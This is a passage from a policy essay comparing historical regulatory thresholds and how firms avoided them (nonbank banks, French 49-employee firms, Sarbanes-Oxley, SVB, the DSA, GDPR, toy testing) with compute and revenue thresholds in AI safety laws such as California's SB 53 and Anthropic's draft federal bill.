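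Companies had filed 53 applications for national nonbank bank charters before April 1984. They filed 388 more in the next 14 months, after the Federal Reserve let a New York banking group take deposits in Florida on condition that it made no commercial loans there. Existing bank holding companies filed about 90 percent of the new applications. These companies were already under the Federal Reserve's supervision and mostly wanted to use the gap to avoid restrictions on entering other states, a different rule from the one that mattered to Sears. A federal court in Florida blocked new national charters in February 1985, but more than 200 nonbank banks existed by 1987.

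GAO had expected most applicants to keep demand deposits and drop commercial lending, because a corporate group can easily lend to businesses through another subsidiary. But 42 percent proposed to give up demand deposits. They lost very little by doing so, because they could offer "NOW" accounts instead. Customers wrote checks on these accounts as usual, but had no legal right to withdraw on demand because the bank kept a right, seldom used, to require notice before a withdrawal.

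In 1984 the Federal Reserve tried to close the gap by regulation. It redefined demand deposits to include any that a bank pays on demand "as a matter of practice" and widened the meaning of "commercial loan". Companies sued, and in January 1986 the Supreme Court struck down both changes without dissent in *Board of Governors v. Dimension Financial Corp.* In its opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the Court accepted that NOW accounts generally serve the same purpose as checking accounts. But Congress had written "legal right", and the justices held that the agency's expertise did not allow it to interpret those words as referring to ordinary practice.

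The Federal Reserve also cited its statutory power to issue rules preventing evasion of the act. The Court answered that the Federal Reserve could use this power only within the limits Congress had set, not to change them. The federal government's lawyers had filed a brief against the Federal Reserve, as had Sears.

Congress corrected the definition in 1987 by making federal deposit insurance sufficient to qualify an institution as a bank. Nonbank banks could no longer avoid coverage by dropping one function, except for existing ones that Congress allowed to continue under restrictions. The change was part of a law meant mainly to rescue the insurance fund for savings and loan associations.

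The same law exempted several kinds of institution by name, including industrial loan companies, which began as small lenders to factory workers. In a few states, these companies could have insured deposits and still fall outside the definition if they took no demand deposits. NOW accounts did not count as demand deposits. Industrial loan companies held $4.2 billion in assets in 1987, when the largest had $420 million. By 2007 they held $270.3 billion. Merrill Lynch's company alone had $78.1 billion, much of it from moving its brokerage customers' spare cash into insured accounts.

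Whether the exemptions did any harm is disputed. Omarova and Tahyar do not claim that industrial loan companies caused the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, and several of the largest became ordinary banks during it. GAO's *Bank Holding Company Act* (2012) found that the exempt institutions, excluding savings and loans, held less than 1 percent of the banking system's assets. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve still wanted to end the exemptions, because these institutions had federal insurance but in most cases nobody supervised the whole corporate group. The exempt institutions and officials at another federal bank regulator considered the existing oversight strong enough.

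Like the 1970 definition, SB 53's top tier covers only companies that meet two conditions, here compute and revenue. A developer can therefore stay out by failing whichever is easier to avoid, and a lab with no revenue is already outside it. Distillation could serve the same purpose as the NOW account, since it produces much the same ability by a method the compute count may not include. However, a large AI company cannot give up revenue as easily as Sears gave up commercial lending, and a dozen developers will not file hundreds of applications that would alert officials to a gap.

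### French firms with 49 employees

French companies take on new duties when they reach 50 employees. They must set up a works council, which represents the staff and has its own budget, as well as a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan. Many more companies report 49 employees than 50 on their tax returns.

Economists call this pattern bunching. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases. If a rule that takes effect at 50 employees is expensive, some firms that would have grown a little past 50 stop at 49, leaving more firms than expected just below the threshold and fewer just above it. Economists use the size of this distortion to estimate what the rule costs firms, based on how much they will sacrifice to avoid it.

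Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2012), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, built a model of this choice and fitted it to data on French firms from 1995 to 2007. In the model, better managers run larger firms. The manager who is just indifferent between stopping at 49 workers and growing to some larger number n satisfies this equation:

αf(49) − 49w = αf(n) − τwn − F

Here α is the manager's ability, f gives the output from a number of workers, and w is the wage. The rules add a fixed cost, F, and raise the cost of each worker by a factor τ. The left side is the firm's profit at 49 workers, and the right side is its profit at the larger size. In one of the paper's illustrations, the rules add 1 percent to the cost of each worker plus a fixed cost equal to 7 percent of one worker's wage. A firm then grows past 49 workers only if it will employ at least 60, so even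 small costs can leave a wide gap in firm sizes.

Garicano and colleagues estimated that the rules cost the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labor. They put the loss to the French economy at 3.4 percent of GDP, most of which occurs because French wages do not fall easily, so unemployment rises instead. If wages could adjust fully, the loss would be 1.3 percent.

These estimates rely on the number of employees that firms declare. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, checked those declarations against payroll records, which are much harder for employers to falsify because they list each worker's dates of employment. The spike at 49 employees disappeared when they recalculated each firm's size from these records using the same definition as the tax return.

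Many of the errors in the tax returns were probably innocent. Only 10 to 20 percent of firms declared exactly the number of workers in their payroll records, and some declared too many. But the share declaring too few jumped from about 50 percent to about 70 percent at the 50-employee line. Firms at or just above the line also became especially likely to leave out exactly enough workers to report 49, such as one for a firm with 50 or two for a firm with 51, which careless counting would not explain.

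Under-reporting headcount also seems to have helped firms avoid works councils. The share of firms with a council rose from around 25 percent to 60 percent when the declared number of employees passed 49. The labor code uses a different measure, based on full-time equivalents over many months, but workers and unions cannot calculate it without access to every contract, so they relied on the public figure from the company's accounts. A wrong headcount in a tax return carried no tax penalty.

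The two groups of economists draw different conclusions about the cost of the rules. If firms grew past 50 employees while declaring 49, the rules held back less growth than the tax returns suggest. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) followed firms that under-declared, compared firms on either side of the threshold, and found signs that it had only limited effects on growth. Garicano and colleagues had considered evasion and reported that their results held up. The payroll evidence is hard to reconcile with a large real effect, because a firm that stopped hiring at 49 would have 49 people on its payroll.

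AI developers calculate their own training compute, usually without showing the public how, so a developer near 10^26 operations might find it easier to adjust the count than the model. The French method would not work here because it needs thousands of firms to reveal a spike. Officials would instead have to compare one developer's declared total with its chip purchases or cloud bills, as the economists did with payrolls.

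### American companies with less than $75 million in public float

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after a series of accounting scandals. The act requires listed companies to report on the internal controls that keep their accounts accurate, and Section 404 also requires an outside auditor to attest to the report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) repeatedly postponed the requirement for companies whose public float, the market value of shares not held by insiders such as directors, was below $75 million.

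CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* (2016) describes compliance costs as substantial and partly fixed, which makes them heaviest for small companies. Congress made the exemption from the auditor's attestation permanent in 2010, so a company just under the float threshold had a lasting reason to stay there. It could do so by borrowing instead of issuing shares, since debt does not count toward the float.

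*Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2009) found that, during the years of postponement, some exempt companies stayed below $75 million because of the rule. According to an earlier draft (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2008), these companies invested less, paid out more cash to shareholders and reduced the number of shares held by outsiders. For example, a company with a float of $80 million could spend $6 million buying back shares and reduce its float to about $74 million.

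These were real changes in how companies operated, unlike the underreporting of employees on French tax returns. Buying back shares is also legal, so an auditor who checked a company's float after a buyback would find nothing wrong.

Dharmapala (2023) looked for the same behavior in the distribution of companies by public float. Standard databases do not report public float comprehensively, so he extracted it from companies' annual filings for 1993 to 2015. He compared the number of companies just below $75 million with the number a smooth curve would predict. He found no detectable bunching in the years before the act, although $75 million was already a threshold for other disclosure rules. Any later bunching would therefore be a response to the new costs rather than to the threshold itself.

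Researchers disagree about how much avoidance matters near the threshold. A study summarized on the CLS Blue Sky Blog measures the effects of the audit rule by comparing companies slightly above $75 million with companies slightly below. This works only if the two groups are otherwise alike. The study quotes an earlier researcher's view that the exact cutoff is unrelated to companies' fundamentals. That plausibly describes how the SEC chose the number, but companies can still sort themselves around it afterward. If those just below have cut their investment to stay there, the comparison will partly measure the effect of avoidance rather than of the audit.

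None of this research shows that most small companies avoided crossing the threshold. Gao and colleagues refer only to "some" firms, and a growing company would often lose more by turning down a profitable investment than it would save on an audit.

The same calculation will discourage AI developers from avoiding coverage, because SB 53's reports cost very little compared with a $140 million training run or $500 million in revenue. But a developer can control its compute far more exactly than a company can control its share price. It could stop a run at 9.9 × 10^25 operations if the last 1 percent made little difference to the model.

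### Silicon Valley Bank and the $250 billion threshold

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required the Federal Reserve to apply stricter standards to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. These included higher requirements for capital, which absorbs losses, and for liquidity, which is cash and assets a bank can sell quickly. A 2018 law raised the general threshold to $250 billion. The Federal Reserve could still apply the stricter standards to banks above $100 billion, but its 2019 rules eased the requirements for many of them.

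Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022, more than four times the old threshold but below the new one. It had bought many long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Its customers were mostly technology companies with deposits far above the insured limit, and in March 2023 they withdrew money faster than the bank could pay. Regulators closed the bank and protected all deposits, including those above the limit, because they feared the panic would spread.

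On April 28, 2023, the Federal Reserve published a review of its own conduct in the failure of Silicon Valley Bank. The review, led by Michael Barr, the vice chair for supervision, first criticized the bank's directors and managers, and then the supervisors, who had not appreciated how vulnerable the bank was. It also found that the changes after 2018 had lowered the requirements on the bank, including those for capital and liquidity (RegReport, *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023).

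The review concluded that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient (quoted in Fortune, 2023). Nobody can test how the bank would have fared in 2022 under the old rules, so the size of the threshold's effect remains a matter of judgment.

Critics thought the review still gave the 2018 changes too much blame. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed* accepted the findings about the bank's managers and supervisors but ranked inflation and the Federal Reserve's own interest rate increases third among the causes, ahead of the 2018 law. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, on the banking law blog bankregblog, called the review's most interesting conclusions, including one about a shift in supervisors' attitude, also its most "nebulous".

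The critics are right that neither the lighter rules nor rising interest rates explain the failure without the bank's own decisions, since many banks faced both without failing. But the threshold can be flawed even if it did not cause the failure. A size threshold of $250 billion is supposed to separate banks whose failure would endanger others from banks whose failure would not. The government's decision to protect every depositor at a $209 billion bank is strong evidence that the threshold put this bank on the wrong side.

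In their advice to California two years later, Bommasani and colleagues cited the $250 billion line as an example of a threshold that directs regulators' attention to fewer firms. Silicon Valley Bank illustrates the risk in the July FRONTIER Act's power to raise thresholds. But federal examiners supervised the bank throughout, whereas an AI developer that drops below the only compute threshold in a frontier law has no supervisor under that law.

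### Counting users under the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and gives extra duties to "very large" ones, those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services create for society, such as the spread of illegal content. The European Commission decides which platforms qualify, but it relies on user numbers that the platforms themselves publish at least every six months, according to the Commission's *DSA* page.

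The messaging service Telegram reported 41 million EU users for the six months to February 2024. Cyprus Mail's *EU in touch with Telegram as it nears criterion for EU tech rules* (2024) reported that the Commission had contacted the company, and Silicon UK's *EU Eyes Telegram User Numbers As It Nears Regulatory Threshold* reported that officials were examining its figures. For the next period, Telegram reported only that it had "significantly fewer than 45 million" users, which officials considered a breach of the act, according to PhoneArena's *Telegram under scrutiny from EU officials about potentially lying about user count*.

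*Telegram Facing Greater Scrutiny from Brussels*, in The European Conservative, cited a Financial Times report that the Commission's research service had begun estimating Telegram's user numbers. Telegram maintained that it obeyed EU law. The Commission confirmed to the European Parliament that it had not designated Telegram as very large. This left the Belgian regulator in charge, because Telegram had appointed its EU representative in Belgium.

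Telegram had more information than anyone else about the user count that determined its duties, and for months the Commission could only question the figure or try to produce a better one. Telegram's figure may have been accurate. A service with nearly a billion users worldwide could plausibly have 41 million in the EU, and a platform that size can grow toward a threshold without trying to stay under it.

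The online fashion retailer Zalando disputed which of its users should count. It sells its own stock and also lets other sellers offer goods on its site through a partner program. The DSA defines an online platform as a service that spreads information supplied by others, so Zalando argued that only the partner program counted, as eucrim summarizes. It used the value of partner sales to estimate the program's audience at about 30 million users. The Commission counted all 83 million visitors and designated Zalando in April 2023.

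The EU's General Court rejected Zalando's challenge on September 3, 2025, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal* (2025). Euronews (2025) reports that the court let the Commission treat all of Zalando's visitors as having seen information from outside sellers because Zalando could not tell which visitors had. It also found that the share of sales was not an adequate substitute, because a customer can look at a partner's shoes and buy Zalando's own. heise online's *Classification as VLOP* reported that the company intended to continue its challenge.

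When a service can separate its functions, only users of the covered functions count toward the threshold. WhatsApp combines private messaging, which falls outside the platform rules, with Channels, which broadcast updates to a wide audience. The European Commission designated WhatsApp only in January 2026, when Channels itself reached 45 million users in the EU (*Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform*, 2026).

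The Zalando ruling suggests a useful rule for AI laws, which is to count all of a developer's computing if the developer cannot show which part went into experiments and which into training a covered model. This would give developers a reason to keep good records. The comparison is limited because outsiders have no equivalent for private training runs of surveying people about which apps they use.

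### Whether AI developers have stayed below a threshold on purpose

The evidence so far does not show any AI developer deliberately keeping a model or its own revenue below a legal threshold. A developer may have done so without it being known, because few publish their training compute and none has an incentive to announce such a decision.

Commentators have mostly predicted how companies might avoid coverage. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports that observers are concerned SB 53 creates a "regulatory cliff", where companies might train models just under 10^26 operations or arrange their business to keep revenue under $500 million. The article names no company that has done either. It also states that no current model reaches 10^26 operations, which seems to conflict with the published estimates for Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.

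A low compute total is poor evidence of avoidance, because developers want to save computing power anyway. OpenAI released the smaller model o1-mini when California had no frontier law in force. A company that trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations in 2026 might have chosen that amount to avoid SB 53, or because it had rented its chips for 90 days.

Unlike in France, statistics cannot show whether developers are avoiding the 10^26 threshold. Only 12 developers appear on the 2025 list of models trained with at least 10^25 operations. Two of them could easily have models just below 10^26 by chance, and outsiders' estimates are often too rough to show whether a model is above or below the threshold.

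Proof of avoidance would have to come from a company's own records. Good evidence would include an internal plan that set the size of a training run based on the law's threshold, a sudden change in how the developer counted reinforcement learning compute after a statute took effect, or a decision to divide one run between two companies without a technical reason. SB 53 protects only the staff of frontier developers from retaliation, so an employee who revealed such a plan might be unprotected because the plan had kept the company from becoming a frontier developer.

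Officials would also need to distinguish lawful avoidance from false reporting. A developer that trains a smaller model to stay under SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations has complied with the law, as Gulf and Western complied with the banking law. Preventing this kind of avoidance requires a better definition. If a developer instead passes the threshold, reports a lower figure, and ignores its duties, it has broken the law, and officials need better access to its records.

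Developers still have little reason to avoid coverage, since SB 53 places only a small burden on them and several of the largest had published safety policies before any law required them. The MONITOR Act would give them a much stronger reason because it would require approval before release. A developer can lose its lead over competitors during a delay of several months, and that lead could be worth more than the last few percent of a training run.

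## Whether coverage rules favour established firms or newcomers

Complying with a safety law costs money, so a coverage definition also affects which developers can compete. Critics of AI regulation often argue that large companies support it because it will burden their smaller rivals. A law can have that effect if it covers everyone, because the fixed costs of compliance weigh most on small firms. It can also do so if it exempts whatever already exists or bases its duties on what large firms already do.

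### The GDPR and small web vendors

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on May 25, 2018, covers companies of every size that handle Europeans' personal data and gives only minor relief to those with fewer than 250 employees. Many of its costs are fixed, because a company needs much the same legal advice and record-keeping whether it has ten thousand users or ten million.

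Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked which technology vendors more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement before and after the GDPR took effect. In the week after it took effect, websites' use of vendors for EU visitors fell by 15 percent. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 percent.

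Economists usually measure concentration by squaring each firm's market share and adding the results. If three vendors have shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, the index is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. If the shares shift to 60, 25 and 15 percent, it rises 17 percent to 4,450. The largest vendor can gain share even while it loses customers, as long as the others lose proportionally more.

Much of the increase came from vendors owned by Google and Facebook. By the end of 2018, both vendor use and overall concentration had returned to their earlier levels, although the effect lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely. Many sites may have considered a large vendor the safer choice because a website can share legal responsibility for what its vendors do with personal data, so the study doesn't show that small vendors could not afford to comply.

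Both explanations apply to AI laws that assign duties by role. The EU AI Act's conformity assessment for hiring software has no size exemption, although the act allows small companies simpler documentation and lower maximum fines. Even if a small firm can afford the assessment, a cautious employer may prefer a vendor with a large legal department. Colorado's 2026 act also has no size exemption, but it requires much less paperwork, so the effect there is probably smaller.

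The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly avoid burdening small firms, because few of them can pay for a training run of 10^26 operations.

### Old power plants under the Clean Air Act

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 set federal emission standards for new and substantially modified plants but left existing plants mainly to the states, whose rules were often less strict. Legislators expected the old plants to close before long, but the difference in rules gave owners a reason to keep them open.

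An owner replaces a power plant when building and running a new one would cost less than running the old one. If the old plant produces electricity for $30 per megawatt-hour and a new one could do so for $26, the owner builds the new one. If pollution controls raise the new plant's cost to $32, the owner keeps the old plant, although the new one would have been cleaner even without controls.

Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue (1993) tested this in *Differential Environmental Regulation*, using data on 44 private electric utilities from 1969 to 1983. They estimated that stricter treatment of new plants raised the average age of the utilities' equipment by about a quarter, or a little over three years. They did not find that this delay in replacing equipment significantly increased emissions. Most of these utilities were local monopolies, so the study measures how long old plants lasted rather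 than how many competitors the law kept out.

The EU's AI Act has a similar provision. Systems already on the market when its high-risk rules take effect are exempt from them unless the design later changes significantly. A vendor that sells a hiring tool before December 2, 2027 can therefore avoid a conformity assessment by leaving the design alone, while a competitor that enters in 2028 needs one from the start. The first vendor also has a reason to put off a redesign that would make its tool fairer.

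Exemptions for existing products matter less for frontier AI than for coal power, because a leading AI model usually has a successor within months, while a coal plant can run for 50 years. Providers of general-purpose models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply with the EU's rules, but few customers will want those models by then. SB 53 likewise requires a transparency report only for new or substantially modified models. However, it covers any person who "has trained" a frontier model, so an established developer cannot avoid its other duties by having started early.

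### Mattel's laboratories

In 2007 American toy companies recalled millions of toys, many of them for lead paint. Mattel issued some of the largest recalls. Congress responded with the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, which requires makers of children's products to have them tested by an accredited laboratory.

The act lets a manufacturer test products in its own laboratory if the Consumer Product Safety Commission finds that the laboratory is protected from the company's influence and would keep consumers at least as safe as an outside one. Any company could apply, but few owned laboratories, so small makers had to pay outside testers. The Commission approved several of Mattel's laboratories in 2009, the same year Mattel paid a $2.3 million penalty over its lead-painted toys.

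Large companies would have had an advantage even without the provision that let them test in-house. If testing one design costs $1,000, a workshop that sells 200 wooden trains pays $5 per train, while a company that sells a million pays a tenth of a cent. Testing in-house reduced the large company's cost further and spared it the wait for an outside laboratory. It is much less clear how many small makers closed because of the law.

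Congress partly corrected the problem in 2011 by using a size threshold to relieve small makers of some outside testing. A maker qualifies if it has no more than $1 million in annual revenue and makes no more than 7,500 units of the product a year. It still has to pay for outside tests for the most serious hazards, including lead paint, which can poison children.

SB 53 also follows the practices of large companies. When Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, it wrote that the requirements would formalize what it and many other frontier developers already did, and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as companies with similar safety policies. A duty to publish such a policy adds little work for these companies. But a newcomer can read and adapt their published policies, whereas a small toymaker could not copy Mattel's laboratories. Established companies probably have a greater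 advantage when a duty requires specialist staff, such as testing a model's knowledge of biological weapons.

### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

"Regulatory capture" usually means that an industry has gained control of the officials who regulate it. In the debate over AI, people also use the term when a company promotes rules to hurt its competitors. On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reports that he also said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was harming startups.

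Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied a week later that startups were among the company's most important customers, so it had no reason to damage them. He also pointed out that SB 53 exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. When endorsing the bill, Anthropic had praised it for focusing on large companies and exempting startups.

The reply about SB 53 is mostly right but slightly overstated. A startup below the law's revenue threshold is exempt from the top tier's duties and the fines, but it must still meet the lower tier's reporting duties if it has trained a frontier model.

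Sacks's account of who caused the state laws is also doubtful. State legislators considered more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, and Anthropic had little to do with many of them, such as those on deepfakes. SB 53 followed the veto of an earlier bill and an expert report that the governor had requested. Anthropic's endorsement may have helped SB 53 pass, but that is a much weaker claim than the one Sacks makes.

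Both men have a commercial interest in the dispute. Anthropic sells AI models and would prefer not to have cheap competitors, and Sacks is a venture capitalist whose firm invests in startups. Their interests are a reason to check what the definitions cover, which does not depend on either man's motives.

### The draft that Anthropic circulated

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

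To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. Independent evaluators would examine developers and their models and notify the department of any imminent risk within 72 hours. A developer could pay its own evaluator, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

Safety advocates objected to the draft for nearly the opposite reason that Sacks did. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft put Anthropic's business interests ahead of safety. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and a court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider how blocking it would harm the developer. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Hashim thought the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on security and on the risks of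 automated AI research, but much weaker overall.

These features would help all covered developers, including Anthropic, by limiting what the government could do to them. That kind of benefit is closer to the older meaning of regulatory capture. It would not give Anthropic an advantage over startups, because a startup outside the definition would not need the protection.

Anthropic soon promised to rewrite the clause overriding state laws, which it admitted was "not precise enough", according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Chinese news article *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that Amodei conceded in December that the company should not have presented the document as if it were a finished bill.

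### Whether the draft would cover most startups

Sacks, who had left his White House job by then, objected to the draft the day after it leaked. In a post, he asked whether 10^25 operations was still the frontier and predicted that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), which reproduces part of the post, describes the dispute as being about where to set the compute threshold.

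But Anthropic had publicly proposed a financial test as well as a compute threshold. In June 2026, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommended rules only for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and only if the developer also earned more than $500 million in AI-related revenue or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

The draft very likely used the same test. Bot Mutiny reports that a company spokesperson said the draft represented the June proposals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, calling it "a translation of those ideas into legislative language".

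However, the draft did not match Anthropic's framework exactly. In the full June framework, Anthropic (2026) wanted any override of state law to be interpreted narrowly, but the company later admitted that the draft's version was too broad. The coverage test may therefore have changed too. If the drafters left out the financial thresholds, Sacks's objection would be much stronger.

A training run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour. If chip performance per dollar keeps improving at the rate Epoch AI reports, the same run will cost about $4 million in three years. Many startups could afford that. Sacks is therefore right about the compute threshold on its own, because a law with no other test would gradually cover a large number of them.

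The financial thresholds would exclude most of those startups. A company with $20 million in revenue and $60 million in research spending would have no duties even if it trained a model with 10^26 operations. Falling chip prices would not change that, because they do not raise the company's revenue or research budget. The law could then cover "most of Silicon Valley" only if most companies there became very large AI businesses.

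The draft might even have reduced some startups' obligations. A developer with a frontier model and $50 million in revenue has the lighter set of duties under SB 53. According to Hashim, the draft would have overridden state laws on frontier AI, including those of California, New York and Illinois. If the draft used the June test, that developer would have lost its state duties without gaining federal ones.

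Sacks has a better case about two groups of newcomers. One is well-funded labs with few or no sales, such as Safe Superintelligence. SB 53's top tier excludes them, but the June test would cover a lab that spent more than $1 billion on research and trained a large enough model. These labs are potential rivals to Anthropic, although there is also a good safety reason to include them.

The other group is fast-growing companies that build products on other developers' models. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, announced in November 2025 that its annualized revenue had passed $1 billion. If such a company fine-tunes an open-weight model that took 2 × 10^25 operations to train, whether it is covered depends on whether the original developer's compute counts. A broad rule on modifications could cover many successful software companies, though these companies could afford to comply.

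The term "AI-related revenue" is also unclear. A company might sell office software for $3 billion a year and add an AI assistant to every subscription at no extra charge. Its AI-related revenue would be far above $500 million if all subscription revenue counted, but zero if only separate AI sales did. Established software companies therefore have more to lose from a broad reading than startups do.

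Cimino's published response did not settle these questions. He mainly answered the safety advocates, and his four points, as Mowshowitz quotes them, were about state laws, the power to block models, the amount of harm required and future updates.

Sacks repeated his objection on November 30. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his view that the threshold was about a hundredth of the roughly 10²⁷ operations used for leading models, and that richer companies could absorb the costs more easily.

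Models trained with 10^25 operations may not stay harmless, even though the leading models use a hundred times more compute. At Epoch AI's best guess for the rate of progress, a developer could match a current 10^27 model with 10^25 operations in two years. At the slowest rate in Epoch's range, this would take less than seven years. A threshold far below the leading models can therefore be reasonable for a law meant to last several years, provided that another criterion excludes the many weak models above the threshold.

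Anthropic had worried about efficient models before the dispute with Sacks began. In its endorsement of SB 53, Anthropic called 10^26 operations an acceptable starting point but warned that the threshold might miss some powerful models. This earlier concern makes it less likely that the company chose the lower threshold just to burden startups. The lower threshold also matches the EU's, which Anthropic already has to meet.

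### Estimates of compliance costs

The reports of Sacks's objection contain no dollar figure. The best-known estimates of an AI law's cost are for the EU's high-risk rules, and most date from 2021, before legislators finished the text.

The European Commission, which had proposed the law, estimated that a supplier would pay €6,000 to €7,000 to bring an average high-risk system worth €170,000 into compliance, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The Center for Data Innovation, whose parent organization receives money from technology companies, estimated that compliance would cost a small business with €10 million in turnover up to €400,000, which would reduce its profits by 40 percent.

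Most of the difference comes from a quality-management system, the set of written procedures a company uses to control how it designs and checks its products. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, who had worked on the cost study for the Commission, estimated that building one from nothing would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain. They objected that the €400,000 figure applied only to a company without such a system, and that many suppliers already had one.

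The critics' estimate is higher than the Commission's because the critics chose an expensive case and the Commission chose a cheap one. A medical device company that adds AI to its scanner would be near the Commission's figure, because older laws already require it to control quality. A new firm whose first product is a hiring tool would be closer to the critics' figure. The gap between the estimates therefore supports the worry about newcomers more than either estimate does alone, because firms without existing quality-control procedures are disproportionately new.

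There is no comparably detailed public estimate for the American frontier laws, but the likely cost can be roughly calculated. If compliance takes five full-time employees at $400,000 each, including overheads, and a $1 million outside audit, the total is $3 million a year. That is probably too high for SB 53, which requires no audit.

| Annual revenue | Compliance cost of $3 million as a share of revenue |
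|---|---|
| $30 million | 10 percent |
| $500 million | 0.6 percent |
| $30 billion | 0.01 percent |

The share of revenue falls steeply with company size, which is Sacks's point about fixed costs. But SB 53's revenue threshold keeps the companies in the top row out of the expensive tier. Among the companies in that tier, one with revenue just above $500 million would spend 0.6 percent of it, 60 times the share for a company with $30 billion, but that is unlikely to decide whether the smaller company survives.

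A law that required approval before release would cost developers much more, mostly through delay. A company with annualized revenue of $500 million that doubles every year would take in about $721 million over the next 12 months. If its growth stopped for three months while it waited for approval of a new model, it would take in about $617 million. The delay would cost it about $104 million, far more than the paperwork. A richer competitor with several models on sale could more easily absorb the delay.

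### The risk from exempt developers

Brock and Evans showed in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering* (1985) that lighter rules for small businesses can be efficient when compliance has a fixed cost. In a simple version of the argument, a firm produces a quantity q, the law prevents harm worth b for each unit, and compliance costs F. Covering the firm is worthwhile if

bq > F

so the law should exempt firms that produce less than F/b. If compliance costs $100,000 and prevents $10 of pollution damage per ton of output, the threshold is 10,000 tons. A small factory falls below it because it does little damage.

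This reasoning works poorly for catastrophic risks from AI, because a model's potential harm does not depend on its developer's sales. A company with ten customers could train a model that helps one of them start an epidemic. The benefit of covering a developer is closer to how much coverage reduces the probability of a disaster, multiplied by the damage the disaster would cause.

Duties that cost $3 million a year are worthwhile if they reduce the annual probability of a disaster causing $1 billion in damage by at least 0.3 percentage points. For a disaster causing $100 billion in damage, a reduction of 0.003 points is enough. These thresholds don't depend on the developer's revenue. The case for covering a small developer depends on whether its model is dangerous and whether reports and audits would make a disaster less likely, both of which are hard to estimate.

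If a $3 million bill forces a startup to close, the public also loses what it would have produced and the pressure it put on larger companies to cut prices. Exempting the startup preserves these benefits but means less is known about its models. That trade-off is worthwhile while small developers are far behind the leaders, but becomes less so as the gap narrows. GLM-5.3 took only six to seven months to match the best closed models at hacking.

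Whether more competition is good for safety is disputed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams that can reduce their safety precautions to finish a powerful AI sooner. In the model, adding teams can increase the danger because each has more rivals to beat. But a market with two or three suppliers leaves everyone exposed to the same hidden flaw and gives those companies more political influence over the rules.

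Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks prefers product liability to an approval regime. Under product liability, people harmed by a product can sue the company that made it. Constantin also notes that strict European liability rules take effect on December 9, 2026. Liability does not require a compute or revenue threshold, so it applies to small developers without a regulator having to identify them in advance.

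However, liability works badly when the harm exceeds what the company owns. A startup with $30 million in assets can pay no more than that for a $1 billion disaster, so it has too little reason to prevent one. The legal scholar Steven Shavell described this as the "judgment proof" problem in 1986. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer would examine the startup before selling it a policy, but the premium might be as large a burden as the regulation Sacks wants to avoid.

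A better way to protect newcomers is to reduce small developers' compliance costs without exempting them entirely. SB 53's lower tier does this by requiring incident reports but no safety framework. Government can also take over expensive work such as testing. Senator Warner's Secure AI Act would have the National Security Agency test dangerous models, which would spare a small developer much of the cost of expert evaluation, although it would still have to hand over its model. The toy law's 2011 amendment similarly lightened small makers' obligations but kept the tests for lead paint.

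### Growing past a threshold

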